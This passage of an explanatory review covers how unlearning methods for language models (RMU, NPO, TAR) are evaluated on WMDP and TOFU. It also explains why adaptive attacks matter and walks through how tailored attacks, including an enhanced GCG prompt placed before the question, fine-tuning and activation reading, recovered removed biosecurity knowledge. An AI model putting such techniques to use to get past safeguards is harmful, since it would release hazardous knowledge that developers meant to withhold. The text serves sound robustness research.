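# Adaptive evaluation of machine unlearning: why tests must be tailored to each case, and what that means for reported results

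## What does unlearning promise, and how is it tested?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer influences it, without retraining it from scratch. Research on it grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people demand that their personal data be deleted, but deleting a record from a company's database doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, made the problem bigger because they memorise parts of the huge collections of web text they learn from. They may later print someone's social security number or text from a Harry Potter novel, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues point out in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024). Authors and newspapers have taken AI developers to court over training on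 their work.

Safety is another reason for unlearning. A model may have learned things that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Developers usually train models to refuse such requests, but users get around the refusals with specially worded prompts called jailbreaks, and anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can train the model to stop refusing. Developers could instead remove the dangerous text from the training data and retrain from scratch, but Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) calls this impractical because the datasets are so large. Unlearning promises to remove the knowledge after training. The Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit behind one well-known method, makes a strong claim for it in its announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*. It says that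 other safeguards teach a model to withhold knowledge, while unlearning removes it "from the model altogether", so a jailbreak has nothing to release.

Nobody can tell by reading the weights whether an unlearning method has removed the material as promised. Testers therefore attack the unlearned model, meaning the model after the method has been applied, and try to recover the material. If they recover it with an attack that did not itself teach it to the model, the method had only hidden it. If they recover nothing, the material may be gone, or the attack may have been poorly suited to the method. How to interpret a failed attack therefore depends largely on whether it was a fixed attack, which is the same for every model, or an adaptive attack, which is designed and tuned with knowledge of the unlearning method.

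### Deleting records and removing a topic

Unlearning can have either of two aims. One is to remove the influence of specific records, such as a novel or everything a named person posted on a forum. The other is to remove knowledge of a topic, such as expert virology, which the model learned from many papers and textbooks that nobody has listed.

Unlearning can remove the influence of particular data without removing the knowledge it contained, and the opposite can also happen. Suppose a newspaper wins the deletion of an article. A model that never saw the article may still answer questions about the event because other papers covered it, so the deletion can succeed while the knowledge remains. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which a company trains a model on mathematical solutions taken without permission from another model and must then remove them. If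 the model merely stops answering those particular problems, it may keep the general mathematical skill it gained from the solutions.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the deletion of given records and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. Much of the literature uses the term more loosely, but their point about standards holds under either usage. There is a definite answer to what a model should look like after given records are deleted, whereas somebody has to choose where a topic ends. For example, if a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, somebody has to decide whether it should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the capital.

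For records the definition runs as follows. Call the training data $D$, the part to remove the forget set $F$, and the part to keep the retain set $R = D \setminus F$. The retrained reference model is a model trained from the start on $R$ alone. Chance enters into training, so the same data can yield many slightly different models, and the definition has to compare distributions. Write $P(\Theta')$ for the distribution of unlearned models and $P(\Theta_R)$ for that of retrained ones. Unlearning is exact if

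$$P(\Theta') = P(\Theta_R),$$

and approximate if the distance between the two, on some stated measure, is at most a tolerance $\tau$. Researchers may measure the distance on weights or on behaviour. For topics they borrow the same vocabulary, but there the forget set is only a sample of text that stands for the knowledge to remove.

Developers can unlearn data exactly if they plan for it before training. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA, which splits the data into shards, trains one model on each in isolation, and combines the models' answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it. This doesn't work for a large language model, which is normally a single network trained on all the data.

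The retrained reference model is usually missing too. Retraining a large language model for every deletion request would defeat the purpose of unlearning, and a single retrained copy may not be enough. The guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies of a model, which *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) ruled out for language models because of the cost. A developer may also have lost the original training pipeline or kept poor records of where the data came from. If the goal is to unlearn a topic, nobody could say which documents to leave out. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the disputed data, or a retraining study on a smaller model.

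Deeb and Roger offer a standard for single facts that needs no second model. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

that is, if the weights after unlearning carry no information about which answer was true. Had the organisation started a year later, the weights would not differ in any predictable way. Anything short of that is hiding. Deeb and Roger cannot compute this quantity directly for a language model, so they estimate it with an attack.

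### How RMU, NPO and TAR work

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the research paper that accompanied the announcement, aims at a topic. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network turns every token (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them up to the next layer. RMU fine-tunes the model, meaning that it trains the model further, until hazardous text produces useless activations at one chosen layer. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

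$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\Big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2\Big].$$

Here $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ and $M_{\text{old}}(t)$ are the activations for token $t$ in the changing model and in the frozen original, and $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction, drawn once and held fixed. The first term pulls activations on hazardous text towards that direction and, through the factor $c$, makes them abnormally large, so later layers can make little use of them. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. RMU changes weights in only three layers. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), much of RMU's effect on the activations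 is along their principal directions, where later training can easily reverse it.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, starts from a list of prompts and the answers to forget. It repairs an older technique called gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set and so makes the known answers less likely. Gradient ascent does not ease off. Even when an answer has almost no probability left, each step pushes about as hard as before, and the model soon produces gibberish. NPO replaces that loss with

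$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\Big[\log\Big(1 + \Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the changing model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as the answer becomes less likely than it was at the start. Write $r$ for the ratio of the two probabilities. Differentiating shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but multiplies the push by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. That factor is 1 at the outset. With $\beta = 1$ it has dropped to about 0.18 by the time the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and it goes on shrinking towards zero. Zhang and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that the slide into gibberish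 is exponentially slower as a result. In practice they also add a term that trains the model on the retain set. NPO does not specify what the model should answer instead, as *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out, and nothing in the formula refers to a retrained reference model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a training method meant to improve tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives changes to the weights. TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. Each round of training simulates an attacker briefly fine-tuning the current model, measures the attacked version's performance on hazardous text, and adjusts the model so that the same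 attack would achieve less. A second term in the training objective protects performance on harmless text. When the training maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack but not the later ones. Rewarding uncertain, spread-out predictions instead blocked the simulated attacker throughout the run.

Tamirisa and colleagues tried up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on the TAR model. After the attacks, it averaged 35.2% correct on biosecurity questions, compared with 64.9% for an attacked RMU model and 70.5% for the model with no safeguard. Guessing gives 25%. TAR also reduced accuracy on general knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7%. Its resistance varied against attacks that train only a small set of weights, and at some learning rates (the size of each training step) outside the range used in TAR's own training.

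### What WMDP and TOFU score

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues had specialists write the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions avoid the most dangerous material and instead cover knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it. Each question has four options, and the model's answer is the letter it rates most likely. A good unlearning method should reduce the score to about 25%, the level expected from random guessing, without lowering scores on other tests, usually MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects. The unlearning method RMU came close on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2% and cybersecurity from 44.0% to 28.2%, while MMLU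 fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. However, the model also lost introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, which the small drop in the MMLU average obscures. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP to compare a new method with RMU and NPO.

Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge. This inference is fair for a model that scored low from the beginning, but much weaker after unlearning, because the method may have disrupted the model's ability to answer without removing the knowledge. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that only 40% of an RMU model's answers came in the right format, and that about 40% of those were correct, well above guessing. WMDP has no retrained reference model that could help determine whether the knowledge is gone.

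TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, allows comparison with a reference model. Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on all of them. The task is then to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (two, ten or twenty). Because the facts entered through a short round of fine-tuning and appear nowhere else, anyone can easily repeat that round without the forget set to obtain the reference model. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models.

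The TOFU benchmark reports two scores. Model Utility combines nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, using a harmonic mean so that one very low measurement pulls down the whole score. Forget Quality is based on a "truth ratio", which is the average probability the model gives to several false answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded true one. A statistical test compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the reference model, and the p-value is the score. A low p-value means the two models are clearly different. A high one means only that the test found no difference in this one statistic. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues first tried reached even the customary threshold of 0.05 when the task was to forget two authors.

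Deeb and Roger's results suggest that methods can look more robust on facts taught by recent fine-tuning, such as those about TOFU's invented authors, than on facts learned in the original training, which are the ones most people want removed. According to Yoon and colleagues, several later papers also use TOFU without its main advantage, the reference model, and count a failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting.

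### The attacks and the access they need

An attack means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker can see and change, and how large the attack budget is. Someone using a model through a company's interface sees its answers and perhaps some probabilities, while someone who has downloaded the weights can inspect and alter everything. The attack budget is the number of attempts, training steps, examples or hours of computing allowed. The attacks fall into six families.

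- Rephrased prompts put the same question in other words, another format or another language, or surround it with irrelevant text. They test whether the method removed a fact or only blocked the usual way of asking for it, and they need nothing beyond the ability to send prompts.
- Optimised prompts come from a program that searches for text which makes the model give the answer. The common versions follow gradients and so need the weights, though an attacker can sometimes reuse the text they find through an ordinary interface.
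- Attacks on activations either read them, typically with a probe (a small classifier trained to pick out the right answer from the model's internal numbers), or edit them while the model runs. Both need access to the inside of the model.
- Pruning deletes some of the weights or units, to see whether the unlearning depended on a small part of the network that an attacker can cut away. It needs the weights.
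- Fine-tuning attacks, also called relearning attacks, train the unlearned model further and check whether the knowledge returns. They need the weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune.
- Membership inference tries to decide from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. It needs output probabilities, and the more demanding versions also need comparison models trained with and without the record.

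A fine-tuning attack can recover forgotten knowledge without training on the answers. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) restored the lost biology scores using ordinary web text. Deeb and Roger train on some of the forgotten facts and test on others that cannot be guessed from them, so any facts that return must already have been in the weights. Membership inference is suited to testing whether records have been deleted, not whether dangerous knowledge has been removed. As Deeb and Roger note, it estimates whether a particular item was in the training data, and a model can know a dangerous fact without having seen that item.

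The first robustness tests of RMU show how much results depend on the choice of test. Li and colleagues trained probes on the unlearned models, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran a standard prompt-optimising attack on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. It broke the original model in under 50 steps but still got gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. They took this as a sign of resilience, but they had tried only one attack on two questions. Deeb and Roger cite later work in which people got hazardous answers out of RMU models with handcrafted prompts.

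To compare attacks across models, it helps to count only what unlearning took away. The recovered share is

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{accuracy after attack} - \text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after unlearning}}.$$

Suppose a model answers 65% of the questions correctly, an unlearning method cuts this to 30%, and an attack brings it back up to 58%. The attack has recovered 28 of the 35 lost points, or 80%. By this measure, an attack that recovers nothing scores zero, and one that trains the model past its original level scores above 100%. Deeb and Roger's "recovery rate" instead divides accuracy after the attack by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If that retraining left the original at 65%, their measure would give 89% here, and 46% for an attack that recovered nothing.

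## What is an adaptive attack, and why is it called impractical here?

A developer who reports that attacks recovered only 10% of what unlearning took away usually wants readers to treat the figure as a ceiling. It is really a floor. The claim behind it covers every attack that the threat model allows, and the developer ran only a few of them. Let $\mathcal{A}_b$ be all the allowed attacks within attack budget $b$, and let $s(a)$ be the recovered share that attack $a$ achieves. A robustness claim states that

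$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_b} s(a) \le s^*$$

for some stated level $s^*$, such as 10%. A tester runs a finite list of attacks $T \subset \mathcal{A}_b$ and reports the best result. Since $T$ is only part of the set,

$$\max_{a \in T} s(a) \le \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_b} s(a).$$

A measured recovery is therefore a lower bound on what someone could recover, provided the attack brought knowledge back rather than teaching it again. Attacks that fall short of $s^*$ don't prove the claim, however many there are, because the next one may exceed $s^*$ and refute it.

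Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. They also explain that the threat model must come first, because without one a claim is usually either impossible to test or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could train an unlearned model on a virology textbook and "recover" virology, but this would reveal nothing about the unlearning. An attack that goes beyond the stated threat model may still be well worth publishing, but it does not refute the claim.

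Random testing is likely to miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Testers therefore have to search for failures deliberately, and the result depends on how good the search is. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that a standard attack measures only a proxy for the worst case, and that a defence can improve the proxy without improving the worst case. They call this "obscurity to an adversary". They cut the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to near zero by using attacks that do not rely on gradients (the slopes that determine which way an optimiser moves).

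The gap between floor and ceiling can be very wide in unlearning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran 11 attacks on models made with eight unlearning methods. All the models came from one Llama model with eight billion weights, which scored 70% on the biology part of WMDP. Representation rerouting, the method that best combined forgetting with general ability, lowered the score to 26%. The best of five prompt attacks raised it only to 28%, recovering about 5% of the lost score, and a tester who stopped there would have reported almost complete removal. The best attack on weights or activations raised it to 66%, recovering about 91%. For RMU, the two recovered shares were about 18% and 70%. Some of the fine-tuning attacks trained the models on biology papers, so part of the larger figures may be new learning.

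### The record from image classifiers

Researchers came to distrust failed attacks through a decade of work on programs that label pictures. Someone can make such a program mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice, which produces an adversarial example. Researchers proposed many defences, some of which added a detector meant to spot and reject altered pictures.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detection methods and varied what the attacker knew. Six of the ten worked much less well than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who did not know that a detector existed. Carlini and Wagner then used full knowledge of each detector to design attacks against it. Against those attacks, five of the methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple sets of images.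 They also tested an attacker who knew the type of detector but not its weights, and who practised on a copy built for the purpose.

One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits, but only because the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack algorithm at the classifier and detector together, it succeeded every time and had to change the pictures only about 10% more than before.

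Carlini and Wagner spent much of their effort choosing a loss function for the attack to minimise. A useful one falls steadily as the image gets closer to fooling both the classifier and the detector. The obvious choice often failed to do this, for instance because its value jumped by several orders of magnitude, and the attack stalled. They warn that such a loss function often makes a defence look far more robust than it is.

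Two years later Carlini, Athalye and colleagues turned that experience into general advice. An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and designs an attack against it specifically. A defence should not rely on keeping its method secret, a principle cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. Running the best published attacks with their default settings is not enough, because people tuned those settings against older defences. For example, a defence may scramble the gradients that an attack follows. The attack then fails, but the pictures that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker who understands the scrambling can look for them another way.

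Researchers did take up the advice. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defences whose authors tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, and each kept substantially less accuracy under attack than its authors had reported, although almost all of those authors had run adaptive attacks of their own. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without asking how it should change for the new one, which turned a tailored attack into a fixed one.

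Tramèr and colleagues say that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that no single strong attack could have broken all thirteen defences. They list six recurring ideas, and even the most common, attacking the whole defence at once, was relevant to only seven. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Their effort went into diagnosis: they read each paper and its code, guessed why the original test might have failed, tried a new attack, and revised the guess.

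Two cases show how specific the faults were to each defence. One defence hid random parts of each picture and filled them in. The defenders' own attack left the classifier 35% accurate. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced that figure, then averaged the attack over many random draws so that it didn't suit just one, and accuracy fell to 15%. In the other case, they expected to fail because the defenders "seemed to have done everything right". That defence gave each label its own detector, which could reject pictures the classifier had assigned to that label. The defenders' attack wasted effort on irrelevant detectors, when it needed to fool only the one for the label the classifier had chosen. Correcting this lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%.

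Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 11% because they thought they could gain little more. The defence and the attack were both simple, the defence showed no sign of scrambled gradients, and more steps and restarts gained only another 1%. They still describe the evaluation as one that "will ultimately always be empirical", and they had no proof that a better attack did not exist.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences for variety, not at random, so this record does not give a failure rate for defences in general. The remark about automation also dates from before language models could write much useful code. *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, has since tested whether language models can break such defences on their own.

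### The claim about unlearning

In February 2025 Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr applied these lessons to language models in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They argue that researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on trained models and defences against them, have moved from image problems they never solved to language problems that are harder to define, solve and test. The version at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

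Rando and colleagues use unlearning as one of six case studies, and write that "the search for adaptive evaluations is impractical" and takes very careful tuning for each scenario. They give no figures for how much work such a search takes. They cite Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2025), *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, and a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues of safeguards against fine-tuning. The rest of their argument suggests that "impractical" means a person has to work out the attack for each method, because no automatic search for language models is as reliable as the ones for image classifiers, which came close to the worst case. It can hardly mean impossible, since people did carry out the studies they cite. Carlini and Tramèr, two of Rando's coauthors, also wrote much of the image-classifier work, so the comparison comes from people who know both fields,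 but it is not independent confirmation.

### Where the reasons apply

Someone who tries to extract a deleted record can check the result against the record, but recovery of a deleted topic is harder to check because a topic has no clear boundary. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues use Spiderman as their example in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024). A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes, or could delete everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, and lose far more than intended. For the same reason, if an attacked model draws a man in a red and blue suit, it is unclear whether the attack has worked. The boundary is even harder to draw for bioweapons, because developers want to keep closely related knowledge of ordinary virology.

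Comparison with a retrained reference model doesn't always show whether unlearning worked. As Bogen and colleagues note, a model that never saw a certain phone number might still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. An attack could therefore appear to succeed even if the developer had removed the data perfectly. Benchmark designers avoid this problem by defining what counts as part of the topic to be forgotten. For WMDP, the topic is whatever its questions cover, which makes an attack easy to score but limits the result to those questions. The phone-number problem matters little for TOFU, because its data is about invented authors.

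Unlearning also has to withstand attackers who face far fewer restrictions. In a typical image test, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and may not modify the classifier. Allowing more would make the test pointless, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it fail. But unlearning is meant to remove knowledge so that even someone who holds the weights can't recover it. Testers therefore allow any prompt, fine-tuning, pruning, and combinations of these. The attacker may even ruin the model's other abilities, as long as they can extract the forbidden facts. Rando and colleagues conclude that protection against so many kinds of attack is much harder to achieve and to test.

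More freedom for the attacker makes it harder to confirm that unlearning worked, but it also makes a single successful attack easier to find. Che and colleagues report that their attacks on weights and activations took less computation than the leading prompt attacks and recovered most of the lost biology knowledge. This suggests that the search is impractical mainly for someone who wants to certify a method, and may be fairly easy for a critic who wants to show that one fails.

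Prompts are hard to optimise because text is discrete. An optimiser can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps, but it can't change a word by a tiny amount, and there are too many possible strings of even 20 tokens to try them all. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether prompt attacks on chatbots were failing because the models were robust or because the attacks were weak. They used brute force to find text that made GPT-2, a small older model, produce a very unlikely word, which gave them test cases with known solutions. They then gave two leading prompt optimisers the same task. The better one solved 11% of the cases and the other 3%. With ten times as much text to work with, they solved about 31% and 10%.

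Carlini, Nasr and colleagues then attacked models that accept pictures as well as text. By adjusting the pictures, they made all four models they tested produce abusive output every time. The poor results of the text attacks therefore did not show that the models were robust. Newer programs for optimising prompts exist, but Rando and colleagues still describe this kind of search as close to random, and note that people writing prompts by hand find worse failures than the programs do.

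The prompt optimiser used in the early test of RMU may have failed only because its search was weak. An attacker with the weights can avoid searching over discrete text, because activations and weights are continuous numbers. The discreteness of text is mostly an obstacle to testing models that people can reach only through an interface.

Fine-tuning attacks are harder to get right than attacks on image defences. Someone who tests an image defence only has to make sure that the gradient with respect to the picture is smooth and leads to adversarial examples. A fine-tuning attack searches the space of the model's weights, which Rando and colleagues say often has a thousand times as many dimensions as the picture. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels and a model with eight billion weights, the ratio is in the millions. The tester can also get more settings wrong, such as the training text,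 its amount, the step size and the choice of weights to change. Five settings with four plausible values each give 1,024 different attacks, and each one requires a training run.

The number of dimensions is probably the smaller part of the difficulty, since developers train models in the same space every day and gradients guide them well enough. The choice of attack settings matters more, because a method may resist the settings its developers thought of but fail against others, as TAR's uneven resistance across learning rates suggests.

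Even a well-chosen attack needs a reliable way to score the answers it produces. Multiple-choice tests give a clean number but show little about what a model could explain in its own words. For free text, researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. An attack that fools the tested model may also fool the judge. And a developer who uses the same judge as a filter inside the product would automatically get a perfect result, because the filter would block every answer the judge considers harmful. Word searches are also unreliable. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues counted an output as toxic if it contained a chosen insult, and in one case the chatbot swore and immediately explained that it was joking.

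In unlearning, a poorly chosen score can mislead in either direction. A high score may not reflect knowledge of biology, because an optimiser might force the model to print a particular answer letter without using any. Che and colleagues guarded against this by requiring each attack to work across questions in general. A low score may mean only that the model is broken. The TAR model that looked best after their attacks scored 36% on the biology questions, but it often struggled to produce fluent text and scored 0.12 on a test of written answers, where the original model scored 0.78. An adaptive attacker also uses the score to guide every adjustment, so if it measures the wrong thing, further tuning optimises the attack for the wrong goal, as happened with the misdirected detector attack in 2020.

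### Opposing views

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their own pessimism. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have stopped studying toy versions of them. The toy versions allowed attackers only tiny pixel changes, a limit nobody expected real attackers to respect. Researchers could set equally artificial limits for language models, for example on the length of a jailbreak, but have mostly chosen to study attackers without limits. Rando and colleagues would like research aimed at scientific understanding to include more problems that are narrow and formal. Schwinn and colleagues (2025) also call for smaller problems with measurable, comparable results in another position paper from the same month, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. TOFU is already such a problem for unlearning, but because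 its facts are recently planted, it may make a method look better than it is.

It may also be easier to stop a model from producing something than to make a classifier right about everything. A classifier must recognise guacamole and never apply that label to a cat, whereas a chatbot should not give instructions for explosives in any context. By this reasoning, unlearning should be easier still, because context no longer matters once the knowledge is gone. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless ones. They also compare the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 with methods that look for a harmful direction in a model's activations, and they count TAR among these methods. But the detectors screened pictures, while TAR changes the model's own weights, so the comparison is loose and the detectors' failure does not imply that TAR will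 fail too.

Some researchers and companies think that perfect robustness is unnecessary if filters, monitoring and some secrecy make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems protect users, but worry that outsiders can't run a proper adaptive test on a system whose parts they can't see. Another limit for unlearning is that these protections work only while the developer runs the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run it without the filters.

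Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack with ordinary attempts, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case and doubt that current tests could reveal it. This is their reply to the most direct objection, that defences are improving. The same doubt applies when the recovered share falls from one unlearning method to the next. The later methods may remove more, or the testers may have kept using attacks that suited the earlier ones.

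## How much did tailored attacks change the verdict on leading methods?

Łucki and colleagues provide the best-documented case of tailored attacks overturning a published result. A standard prompt attack had extracted nothing useful from an RMU model. They worked out why it had failed, changed it, and recovered about 70% of the biology score that RMU had removed. Another of their attacks recovered all of it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls their work the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation of leading unlearning methods.

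They compared three altered versions of Zephyr-7B. One was the RMU model that Li and colleagues had published. They trained the other two themselves, one with NPO and the other, as a baseline, with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of safety training. DPO trains a model to prefer one answer over another, in this case a refusal over the correct answer to a hazardous question. If unlearning removes knowledge and safety training only suppresses it, attacks should recover much less from the RMU and NPO models than from the DPO model.

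The main test was the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. WMDP counts the answer letter the model rates most likely, so a model that would refuse or write gibberish still gets a score. The original Zephyr scored 64.4%. Before any attack, the altered models had similar scores, with RMU at 29.9%, NPO at 29.5% and DPO at 27.9%. They differed more on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, where the original scored 58.1%, RMU 57.1%, NPO 52.1% and DPO 49.7%.

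Łucki and colleagues assumed an attacker who can read and change everything inside the unlearned model, and who also has the original model or a close substitute. Li and colleagues, who developed RMU, made a narrower claim about a model that people can reach only through a company's interface. They had already found that fine-tuning restored the cybersecurity score, and had placed that attack outside their threat model. They also wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. Most of the new attacks therefore test whether the weights still contain the knowledge, and don't refute a claim about users of an interface. The adapted prompt comes closer to refuting that claim, because anyone can paste in the text once somebody with the weights has found it.

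### Why the standard prompt attack missed RMU

Li and colleagues ran an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which is usually used against models that refuse. It adds text after the question and adjusts that text until the model begins its reply with a chosen phrase of agreement. A model trained to refuse will often keep complying once it has started.

RMU models break down when certain words appear, rather than refusing to answer. Łucki and colleagues traced one biology question through the network and found that the activations changed abruptly at the first token of "virulence". The same distortion appeared in almost every later token but in none of the earlier ones. The trigger is crude, and a harmless question can set it off. When asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the model began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled a word and became incoherent.

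They also supplied the opening of a correct answer and let the model continue, but it still produced gibberish. GCG would therefore not have helped even if it had succeeded in eliciting such an opening. The text GCG added also came at the end of the prompt, after the distortion had already set in. This kind of language model processes text from left to right, so later words cannot alter the activations of earlier ones.

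A third problem concerns the gradients that GCG follows. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, explained it with a short derivation. RMU's target for the activations, $c\mathbf{u}$, is the same whatever the hazardous text. Write $\epsilon$ for the small remainder, $g$ for the later layers and $J$ for the attack's loss. Then for every token $x_i$

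$$\nabla_{x_i}\, J\big(g(c\mathbf{u} + \epsilon)\big) \approx 0,$$

because $c\mathbf{u}$ does not depend on the tokens and $\epsilon$ is close to zero. The attacker changes a word, the loss hardly moves, and the search has nothing to follow.

Dang and colleagues took this as an explanation of RMU's robustness, and cited the two-question test by Li and colleagues in support. Researchers working on image classifiers had instead learned to treat the same symptom as a sign that the attack needed changing. The derivation also assumes that RMU scrambles every token in a hazardous passage. But Łucki and colleagues saw that the tokens before the first trigger word are not scrambled, so an attacker can still influence the model by adding text at the front.

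Their adapted attack, enhanced GCG, adds its text at the front, in the hope that the model never recognises the topic. They built it on an existing program by Thompson and Sklar and made two groups of changes. They used the first group against all three models. As well as certain words in the reply, they made the search target activations in the altered model that resemble those of the original Zephyr on the same text, and they updated that target as the added text changed. They also dropped a requirement that the added text read naturally, and solved easier questions first, using the results as a starting point for harder ones.

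The second group of changes applied only to RMU. The attack compared activations at the three layers that RMU modifies, starting within the question rather than at the answer. It also gave more weight to early tokens, because one distorted token disrupts those that follow. Someone who knew only that GCG had failed would not have thought to make these changes.

Łucki and colleagues used six questions to search for a short string of text, then put that string in front of all 1,273 questions. RMU's score rose from 29.9% to 53.9%. A single short string cannot contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the knowledge must have come from the model.

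It is hard to say how much the verdict changed, because the old and new tests differed. Li and colleagues ran GCG on Yi-34B, a larger model, with one question at a time and free-text answers. Łucki and colleagues ran their version on Zephyr-7B and scored answer letters. Their tables don't include ordinary GCG on the same questions. There are good reasons to expect it to fail there, but nobody has measured how many of the 24 points came from the adaptation.

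A smaller experiment in the same paper gives a cleaner comparison. Rephrasing questions, translating them, adding examples of bad behaviour and inserting stray characters at regular intervals had all failed to help much. Łucki and colleagues then used the activations to find where the distortion entered, and disturbed the text only there. This brought the RMU model within 2.2 percentage points of the original model on the same altered questions.

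### What each attack recovered

RMU lowered the biology score from 64.4 to 29.9, a loss of 34.5 points. The adapted prompt raised it to 53.9, recovering 24.0 points, or 70% of the loss. NPO lowered the score by 34.9 points, and the prompt recovered 16.5 of them, or 47%. The table gives the accuracy after each main attack, with the recovered share of the loss in brackets.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
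|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading the layers | 31.8% (6%) | 38.6% (26%) | 48.2% (56%) |
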